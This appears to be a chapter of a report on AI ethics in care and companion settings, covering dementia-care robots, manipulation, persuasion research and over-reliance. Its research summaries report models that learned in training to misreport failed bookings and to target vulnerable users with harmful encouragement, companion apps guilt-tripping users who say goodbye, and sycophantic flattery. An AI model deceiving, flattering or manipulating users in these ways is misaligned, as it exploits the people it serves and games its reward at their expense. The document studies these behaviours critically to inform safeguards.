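| Seal: "I don't eat. I only need charging." | Yes | Edith may be reassured or more confused |

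A "therapeutic lie" is what carers call a lie told for the good of a person with dementia. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) gives the example of a resident who asks where their dead parent is and a carer who replies that the parent will come tomorrow. Carers also use such lies to relieve stress, get someone to take medicine, prevent aggression or save time on explanations. A lie told to save time may help the carer more than the resident, even if it is called therapeutic.

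An older approach, reality orientation, was to correct such mistakes. This can be cruel, because a woman who has forgotten that her mother died may grieve again each time she is told. In validation, a method developed by the social worker Naomi Feil, the carer responds to the feeling behind the words. Edith may be worried about the seal, or may like having something to look after.

Edith's question is easier to answer than one about a dead parent, because the nurse can say something both comforting and true. PARO does need charging, and its charger looks like a baby's dummy, so a nurse who plugs it in and says she is seeing to him is not lying. She is still deceiving Edith by sustaining her false belief, but this is much milder than inventing a fish supper, and the next shift doesn't have to keep up a story.

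If Edith asks outright whether the seal is real, she should get her son's answer, put gently. He may also know whether she always hated being humoured, and the staff should take that into account. But if he corrects her only because it pains him to see her fooled, he is relieving his own distress and may add to hers.

A robot should have less freedom to lie than a nurse. The nurse can watch Edith's face and change her approach, whereas a talking robot would repeat its mistakes in every home that bought it. The company deciding when the robot may lie would also benefit from residents growing attached to it. An opinion article in Technology and Society accepts that deceiving patients with dementia may sometimes do them good, but asks whether this justifies giving robots the capacity to deceive. It doesn't in the case of Edith's question, because a robot could answer truthfully or call the nurse.

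Sparrow and Sparrow's argument applies best to people like Edith. Her comfort probably depends on believing that the seal is alive, and if she wants to care for a living creature, the seal does not give her that. Whether she is worse off depends partly on what the seal replaces. (The section on companionship reports the trials of PARO's effects.) If a visitor with a real dog stops coming because Edith has the seal, she has lost something she would have wanted. And if she gets out of bed at two in the morning to feed the seal, the staff should charge it out of her sight, even if they answered her question kindly.

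## Manipulation: how it differs from persuasion, and what the evidence shows

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. It often relies on deception, but it doesn't have to. If a companion app answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?", the reply isn't false, but it may keep someone talking when they wanted to go to bed. Persuasion gives people reasons and lets them judge for themselves. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, so someone who hands over a wallet at knifepoint may have judged the situation correctly.

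Manipulation is also different from persuasive power. An experiment can measure persuasive power by counting how many people changed their minds, but the count would be the same whether good arguments or tricks persuaded them.

### Hidden influence, faulty attitudes and pressure

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how people think or feel to steer them, without their awareness, towards the manipulator's ends. One of their examples is Uber, whose app told drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330. Drivers could see the message but were less likely to notice that the target was arbitrary and that the message exploited people's preoccupation with goals.

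The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this approach influencer-centred because it depends on the influencer's intention. A salesman who frightens a customer into buying flood insurance is manipulating her if he knows that her house is on a hill, safe from flooding, but not if he sincerely believes that it will flood, even if he is wrong.

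Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, sulking or making someone feel guilty. These tactics are a problem for the hidden-influence definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips are rather hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. One reply is that the influencer's intention can be hidden even when the influence is obvious.

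### A sad robot, a tired shopper and a lonely innkeeper

Suppose Walter, who is 81, tells his care robot that he will skip today's exercises. The robot lowers its voice and says, "Oh. I was looking forward to it." In another home, a woman asks her assistant for a dinner idea at ten at night after a long shift, and it suggests a meal kit that is labelled as sponsored. In a game, a player is about to log off, and an innkeeper begs the player not to leave her alone in the dark. The table shows when each case would count as manipulation under each definition.

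| Case | Hidden influence | Noggle | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad robot | If Walter can't tell that designers chose the tone to move him | If they meant him to feel guilt they think groundless | Barely, unless it happens often |
| Sponsored meal kit | If the software chose the moment because she was tired | If the company meant her to want the kit more than she has reason to | No |
| Begging innkeeper | Only if the purpose of the plea is hidden | If the studio meant the player to feel a groundless duty to stay | Yes |

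A robot's voice must have some tone, but its designers do not have to choose a sad one to make people feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges (subtle influences meant to improve people's choices), which is that some influence is unavoidable. It notes that passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into one another, but that this does not entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door. Instead of sounding sad, the robot could remind Walter that his physiotherapist expects his hip to stiffen if he misses two days, which gives him a reason he can weigh.

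Exercise is good for Walter, which may help to justify influencing him but doesn't settle whether the influence is manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is the damage to people's autonomy. Walter's hip could improve while he loses some control over how he spends his mornings. A robot can also keep up the pressure more easily than a relative, who would soon get fed up with asking eight times a day. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems don't tire and can check in with someone at whatever frequency best persuades them to exercise.

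In the meal kit example, the definitions differ most on timing. The assistant has exploited the woman's tiredness if its software has learned that tired people buy more, but not if it would have made the same suggestion at noon. She cannot learn of this exploitation from the "sponsored" label, and the pressure definition does not cover it. Susser and colleagues describe a related case from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading and said the feature was not meant for targeting advertisements.

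A chatbot's wording can also exploit shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared chatbots instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books with chatbots that only included those books among their suggestions. The persuading chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book and attached more caveats and warnings to the others. Without the instruction to persuade, these differences almost disappeared. A customer who sees only one conversation would struggle to detect this slant, so it fits the definition of hidden influence well.

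An innkeeper in a game can legitimately beg the player's character not to leave the inn as part of the story. But if the software triggers her plea whenever the player opens the menu to quit, the plea is meant to keep the real person playing, and its place in the story no longer justifies it.

None of these definitions easily covers all three cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes open guilt trips, and defining it as pressure excludes the case of the tired shopper. Noggle's definition can cover both, but only if someone intended the effect.

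### Whether anyone has to intend it

An LLM may beg a player to stay although no designer told it to. It may have learned to do this from the many clinging lovers in its training text, or from users who gave high ratings to replies that sounded attached to them. The model may have no intentions. If so, the plea isn't manipulation under Noggle's definition until someone at the studio notices that it keeps people playing and decides to leave it in.

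One could instead define manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence by someone who doesn't care whether it helps the other person judge well. A company that trained a model only to lengthen conversations could then be manipulating people even if it didn't know about the begging. This definition works better for such systems than looking for intentions inside the model. Its weakness is that it also covers a lot of ordinary advertising.

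A court deciding on a fine has good reason to ask about intent, including what the studio knew and when. A tester can decide whether to remove the plea without that information, because a player kept up until one in the morning is just as tired whether or not anyone planned it.

### The same skill in tact and manipulation

Some of the danger may come from social competence itself. The argument runs as follows:

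1. To be tactful, an agent has to represent what a person believes and feels, and predict how a remark would change it.
2. To manipulate that person skilfully, it needs the same representation and the same predictions.
3. Training that improves an agent's tact therefore also improves its ability to manipulate.
4. Whether it uses the ability that way depends on its goals.

Let M(s, a) be the state an agent expects action a to produce in a person whose present beliefs and mood are s. Tactful and manipulative agents use the same M, but a tactful agent chooses the action whose result is best for the person, while a manipulative agent chooses the one whose result is best for someone else.

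Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested a version of M without conversation. They turned the Sally-Anne story into a planning task. The model has to give Sally a false belief about where her marble is, for example by sending her out of the room before moving it, rather than predict where she will look. Other tasks required the model to produce true beliefs, or beliefs about what another character believes. Six models each attempted 600 tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people split the tasks between them, using a click-and-drag version, so that each task was attempted once.

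GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. Of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded in 350 (80%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 209 (48%) and the older Claude 3 Haiku in one. Models' ability to plan how to lead someone into a mistake has therefore grown quickly, and models stronger than GPT-5 have since appeared.

These results support the claim that models have the shared skill. True beliefs were easier to produce than false ones, because creating a false belief also requires controlling what the character does not see. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models, so any protection it offers may not last.

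We can learn much less from the results about how likely models are to manipulate people. The researchers gave the models their goals, so the tasks cannot show when a model would choose to mislead someone. Unlike Walter, the characters went wherever the model sent them and had no moods to read.

Not all influence depends on understanding the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on personalisation. One study found that messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. The research on goodbyes shows that some manipulative tactics need no model of the user. Making agents less perceptive would also make them less helpful, because a robot that cannot tell when Walter is in pain will not offer him a shorter session.

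### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user wants to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged which of the 200 replies collected from each app were manipulative.

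The researchers counted 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps (37.4%) as manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, produced no manipulative replies. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the character only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Without these, roughly a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative. In some of those, the character implied that it would suffer if abandoned, and in others it pretended to hold the user back.

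To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. The participants then had to say goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of the same six replies, except that the ordinary goodbye was worded more neutrally. They then rated their intention to stop using such an app, among other things. The table gives averages.

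| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| The companion has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" and a reproach | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

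The paper's headline result is that such replies raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was very low, since most people who got an ordinary goodbye sent nothing more. The most effective reply extended engagement by about 80 seconds.

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. People who stayed did not enjoy the conversation more. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it, as Nass's students were to their computer. One person whose companion had pretended to restrain them suggested talking again after eight that evening.

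The extra messages show that the replies were persuasive. The case for calling them manipulative is that they prolonged conversations without giving people a good reason to stay. A teaser need not be manipulative if something useful follows. But a robot that knows Walter's tablets are still by the sink can tell him so without first announcing that it has something to tell him.

Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and many may not have been in a hurry because they were being paid for their time. A further experiment with 1,160 people found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but both are too short to show how people would respond to a companion they have known for a year. They may find a teaser harder to ignore, or they may have learned to ignore it.

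People said goodbye in only 11.5% of conversations with Flourish. If users of the other five apps said goodbye as often, about 4% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye (0.115 × 0.374 = 0.043). The share would be higher among heavy users, because people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

Market pressure is unlikely to remove the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing". Participants recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but it did not make them want to quit the app, as pretending to grab the user or claiming to exist only for them did. A company that tested these replies on its customers would have a commercial reason to drop the ones that made people want to quit and keep the promise of "one more thing".

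### Out-persuading debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of LLMs and skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

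The models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional fundraisers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they trailed it by about 4 points instead of 6, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

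The models' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much they wrote. The models averaged 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead disappeared.

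In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. The effects on both donations and policy views faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

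Most of this is ordinary persuasion, since the models had instructions to offer information and participants could see the arguments. A few features come closer to manipulation. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Noggle would call a false claim manipulative only if someone meant it to mislead, but 37 claims that arrive faster than a reader can check them may bypass judgement even without that intent. Hackenburg and colleagues say the long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

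A care robot that speaks may not have the same advantage. At 150 words a minute, it would need about two minutes to read out one of the models' typical messages, and Walter would probably interrupt. The experiments did not test speech. They also paired strangers for one conversation per topic, whereas a robot at home can raise the same subject every morning with an owner who may have come to trust it.

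### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can also learn manipulative behaviour in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, to earn good ratings from users simulated by other models. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they asked for support and rewarded agreement.

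The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else sensible advice, and it could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose encouragement earns a rating of +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. If a model cannot tell users apart, its average rating for encouragement is

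0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

so it learns not to give it. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users and earn +1 each time. In the training formula from the section on acceptable behaviour, each context has its own probabilities, so the size of the vulnerable group has no effect on the best solution, though a rare group does give the model fewer examples to learn from. This is the best support for the argument that social competence raises the risk, because the harm depends on the model's ability to recognise who will welcome bad advice.

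The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The study therefore shows what training can produce under these conditions, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues point to research from the same period in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the real people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

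The closest case in a product since then is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was sycophantic. But it praised almost anything, which suggests that it flattered users in general rather than targeting a few vulnerable ones.

### What might prevent it

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding models for long conversations or high ratings. The evidence for it is encouraging but indirect. In the experiment with sponsored books, the slanted descriptions almost disappeared when the chatbot had no instruction to persuade. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative goodbyes, but it differs from the other apps in more than its finances. Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertisements, yet their rates of manipulative goodbyes were 13.5% and 59%, so a company's source of income evidently doesn't determine how its characters behave.

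Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data does not reliably prevent manipulation. When Williams and colleagues used another model to do this, it often helped, but no version of the filter was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, however, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

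Tests on randomly chosen user profiles can miss harm that affects few users. If 2% of users get harmful advice, a test with 50 random profiles has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Testers can instead send the same message twice, once from a user described as independent and once from a user described as lonely and easily led, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues used a pair of this kind to illustrate the targeting of vulnerable users. The method takes little effort, but it finds only differences triggered by details the testers thought to vary. A model might also respond to details they overlooked, such as spelling mistakes or messages sent at three in the morning.

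Audits of conversation logs can pick up some of what testers miss, since they cover real users. A company could automatically count how often its characters respond to a goodbye with a plea or a teaser, without any employee reading the conversations. Outsiders can do a smaller audit with test accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but they can't see how a character treats someone who has been talking to it for a year. The results of more open-ended searches depend on who or what judges the conversations. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, LLM judges reliably recognised open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtle steering, so human reviewers would still have to read a sample. Because these conversations are intimate, users ought to know beforehand that someone may read them.

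Limits on length and speed would reduce persuasive power, judging by the debate experiments, but they would also weaken good explanations and would do nothing about goodbyes. The teaser about "one more thing" is only 13 words long. Labels are not very promising either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. (The European Union has banned some manipulative systems outright, and a later section explains how far the ban reaches.)

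A developer can use a runtime guardrail that detects when someone is saying goodbye and stops the AI from responding with pleas, teasers or reproaches. It would need exceptions for emergencies and for information the user would want. If Walter says goodnight and hasn't taken his evening tablet, the robot should mention the tablet and then say goodnight.

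## Over-reliance: when trust exceeds reliability

Over-reliance means following or depending on a system when it is wrong or unfit for the task. It can cause harm even when the system doesn't manipulate anyone. For example, if a care robot reminds a patient about his evening tablet for a year, he may stop checking the pillbox himself and then miss a dose on the day the reminder fails.

It is a failure of judgement and doesn't require any attachment. A man who dislikes his assistant may still take the wrong dose because it told him to, and a woman who adores her robotic cat may rely on it for nothing. (The next section covers emotional dependence.)

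### Trust, reliance and two ways to get them wrong

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and people can rely on a system they don't trust. For example, a night nurse may distrust an alarm and still act on it because she has no time to check.

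Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See describe harm from both. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

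People also need to judge separately how far to trust each of a system's functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A resident who trusts her robot moderately in everything may trust it too little to tell the time and too much to advise her on mixing medicines.

Researchers can measure the two errors in people's behaviour separately:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed / all wrong answers

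under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Two users can have the same overall rate of agreement with an assistant but different rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose the assistant is right 90 times out of 100, and each user follows it 90 times. One follows every right answer and no wrong ones, so both her rates are zero. The other follows right and wrong answers at the same rate, 81 of the 90 right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones, so his over-reliance rate is 90% and his under-reliance rate is 10%.

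Someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong may still do best to follow a system that is usually right, so even a sensible user's over-reliance rate can be above zero. People may also agree with a wrong answer that they would have given anyway. Some experiments therefore ask for a decision both before and after the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, uses a "switch rate", which is how often people accept the system's answer when it disagrees with their own.

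### A distress alert that is usually false

Suppose a care robot checks residents for signs of distress and alerts the staff. In 1,000 checks, the resident is in distress 20 times. The robot detects 90% of those cases (its sensitivity) and raises no alert in 95% of the other checks (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
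| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability that an alert is right is

P(distress | alert) = 18 / 67 = 0.27

Nearly three alerts in four are false, because the robot mostly checks people who are fine. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since 949 of the 1,000 results are correct, but a device that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

After a week of false alarms, staff may begin to ignore the alerts, which is under-reliance. If they ignored half of them at random, nine people whose distress the robot had detected would get no response. Only 2% of all checks involve distress, but distress is about 13 times as likely when the robot gives an alert, so alerts are well worth checking.

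Staff can also make the opposite mistake and cut their own rounds because the robot is watching. Suppose the rounds would catch 60% of cases, and the robot and the staff miss cases independently. Together they would miss 0.8 cases per 1,000 checks (20 × 0.10 × 0.40), while the robot alone would miss two. A manager might accept relying on the robot alone, because the rounds alone would miss eight.

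But the robot's misses probably won't be spread evenly among residents. It may read faces badly, as an earlier section explained, and if Parkinson's disease has stiffened one woman's face, the robot could miss her distress every time. Ending staff rounds would then remove her only protection. Staff who understand this weakness can keep visiting her and rely more on the robot for other residents.

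### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. It guided half of the 26 participants in the main experiment badly, sometimes entering the wrong room and going round in circles (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

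The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through, and all 26 followed its directions.

That may have been reasonable, because there was smoke in the corridor they knew and the exit at the back could have been safer. The follow-up trials are stronger evidence of over-reliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in, which was safe. A few went towards a dark room even though furniture blocked it.

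The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several alternative explanations from the researchers. The participants were mostly students, who may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that people in simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The experiment therefore shows that people under pressure may follow a robot despite its past mistakes, but not that they will do so in every situation.

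### Health advice from assistants

Patients usually have time to think about an assistant's advice, but they may still be unable to judge it. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, most of them under 35, read descriptions of symptoms and chose among three diagnoses. They then heard a spoken recommendation and chose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted it, compared with 1.2% of trials where the recommendation agreed.

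The researchers scripted the recommendations to disagree with participants half the time, whatever the participants chose. They did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the 45.7% measures deference, not acceptance of errors. It does show how easily someone could abandon a correct guess when confidently contradicted.

Agreement from the software carries a different risk. It raised participants' confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, whereas contradiction barely lowered it. If the software agrees with a patient's mistaken guess that her chest pain is indigestion, she may feel surer and delay seeing a doctor.

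*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to bad advice. Physicians first rated the accuracy of AI-written answers to medical questions. The 300 participants found even the inaccurate answers trustworthy and said they would be inclined to follow them. Participants only said what they would do, and the questions were other people's, so a patient with real symptoms might be more careful.

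People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. The LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Participants often left out important symptoms and did not always adopt a correct suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but a model's score when tested alone is a poor estimate of how well its users will do.

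Experience with an assistant does not necessarily correct people's trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some had an LLM that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested how persuasive the LLM had become.

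When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, the reliable LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no real difference. Even with feedback, the previously reliable LLM could still persuade people of a false answer in the last conversation.

The two-option questions were difficult enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the LLM against. Many patients are in the same position. A cough usually goes away on its own, so a patient who recovers after an assistant recommends herbal tea doesn't learn whether the advice was good.

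### Warmth, voices and bodies

A friendly manner may make errors easier to accept. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A warm version of the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while a neutral version gave the same information plainly. Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

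People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement (odds ratio e^0.72 = 2.05), so someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about 67% of the time. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong.

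Participants' accuracy did not measurably fall on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have chosen another wrong one. The study is better evidence that warmth changes whom people agree with than that it leaves them worse informed.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), found a similar effect with a robot dog. Eighty students took turns with the dog to search for hidden cubes. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either followed the students and danced when they succeeded, or stayed in place and ignored them. It then recommended answers to nine pattern puzzles, and five of its recommendations were wrong.

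Students whose dog had searched badly copied more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, though this difference was only borderline significant. With an attentive dog, they copied about as many as students whose dog had searched well. Attentiveness had a much clearer effect on trust in the questionnaire. In interviews, some students excused the attentive dog's mistakes because they made mistakes themselves. A hidden operator controlled the dog, and the researchers had told everyone that it was still learning, which may have made its failures easier to forgive.

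Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants did not defer measurably more to a human-like voice that breathed audibly and hesitated than to a flat, mechanical one. They did rate the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. However, both voices sounded fairly artificial, and the estimate for changed diagnoses was too imprecise to exclude a large effect.

A more convincing voice might influence people more, or the software's recommendation may matter more than how it sounds. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an LLM persuaded people far more than its answer alone, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. None of these experiments compared the same advice with and without a robot's body, so they cannot show how much a body adds to its influence.

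Age may also affect how people respond to a robot's mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that deliberately made mistakes while feeding or bathing people. Younger adults lost some trust in the feeding robot after its errors, but older adults' trust did not change significantly. Older adults may notice fewer errors, or they may care more about other qualities in a robot.

### Lost skills and human contact

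People may also lose the ability to manage without a system. The closest evidence from health care comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. Doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

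The study was observational, so heavier workloads or differences between patients may explain part of the fall. It also concerned a visual skill. A carer who waits for a distress alert might similarly lose the habit of noticing a resident's untouched breakfast, but there is little direct evidence of this.

Users' own abilities can also suffer, depending on how an assistant helps. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than pupils who had none, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The pupils were learning a new skill, whereas Walter already knows how to manage his tablets. For a person with dementia,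 a reminder may replace an ability already lost.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on whether the person will need it again. Few people regret no longer memorising telephone numbers. But Walter will regret no longer keeping track of his tablets himself if his robot stops working overnight, as Moxie did when its maker closed. The public seems to worry little about this. Only 4% of the Americans surveyed by Mathur and colleagues mentioned that social AI might weaken people's abilities or judgement.

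In care homes, the main hope is that robots will free staff to spend time with residents. Rachman and colleagues imagine a home in 2036 where humanoids carry laundry and make beds while the staff chat with residents and help them enjoy their meals. But a manager could instead use the time saved to employ fewer people.

The evidence for either outcome is weak so far. *Robots Won't Save Japan* (Wright, 2023) describes a Japanese care home where robots made extra work because staff had to move, clean and supervise them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared Japanese nursing homes and found that adopting robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. Many of those robots lift or monitor residents, so their effects may not carry over to robots that talk. Neither study shows how much conversation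 residents gain or lose.

There is even less evidence on family visits. Relatives might come less often because the robot keeps a grandmother company, or more often because it reports that she has had a bad week. A care home could find out by counting the visits in its visitors' book before and after the robot arrives, preferably comparing the change with that at similar homes that have no robot.

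### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

One remedy is for the system to say how unsure it is. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI. When the AI began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

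Stated uncertainty did not remove the problem. Participants with access to the AI still did worse overall than those without it, according to Yazan and colleagues. An assistant that hedges every answer also doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, and it may lead them to reject good advice. For the distress alert, a figure would be more useful than a phrase. If the screen shows that about one alert in four is real, a nurse knows she should look in but doesn't need to rush.

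An apology is a less reliable remedy. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust in a robot after it acknowledged its errors and apologised. That helps if people had trusted the robot too little, but their trust should fall if it has just given the wrong dose for the second time.

Developers can also prompt people to think or check before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestion did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

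An optional way to check a chatbot's answers does little for the people who most need it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit them. Visiting ordinary websites did not improve accuracy, but the researchers had picked questions on which search results are misleading. Checking may work better for simpler facts. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, mainly because it supported answers that were already right.

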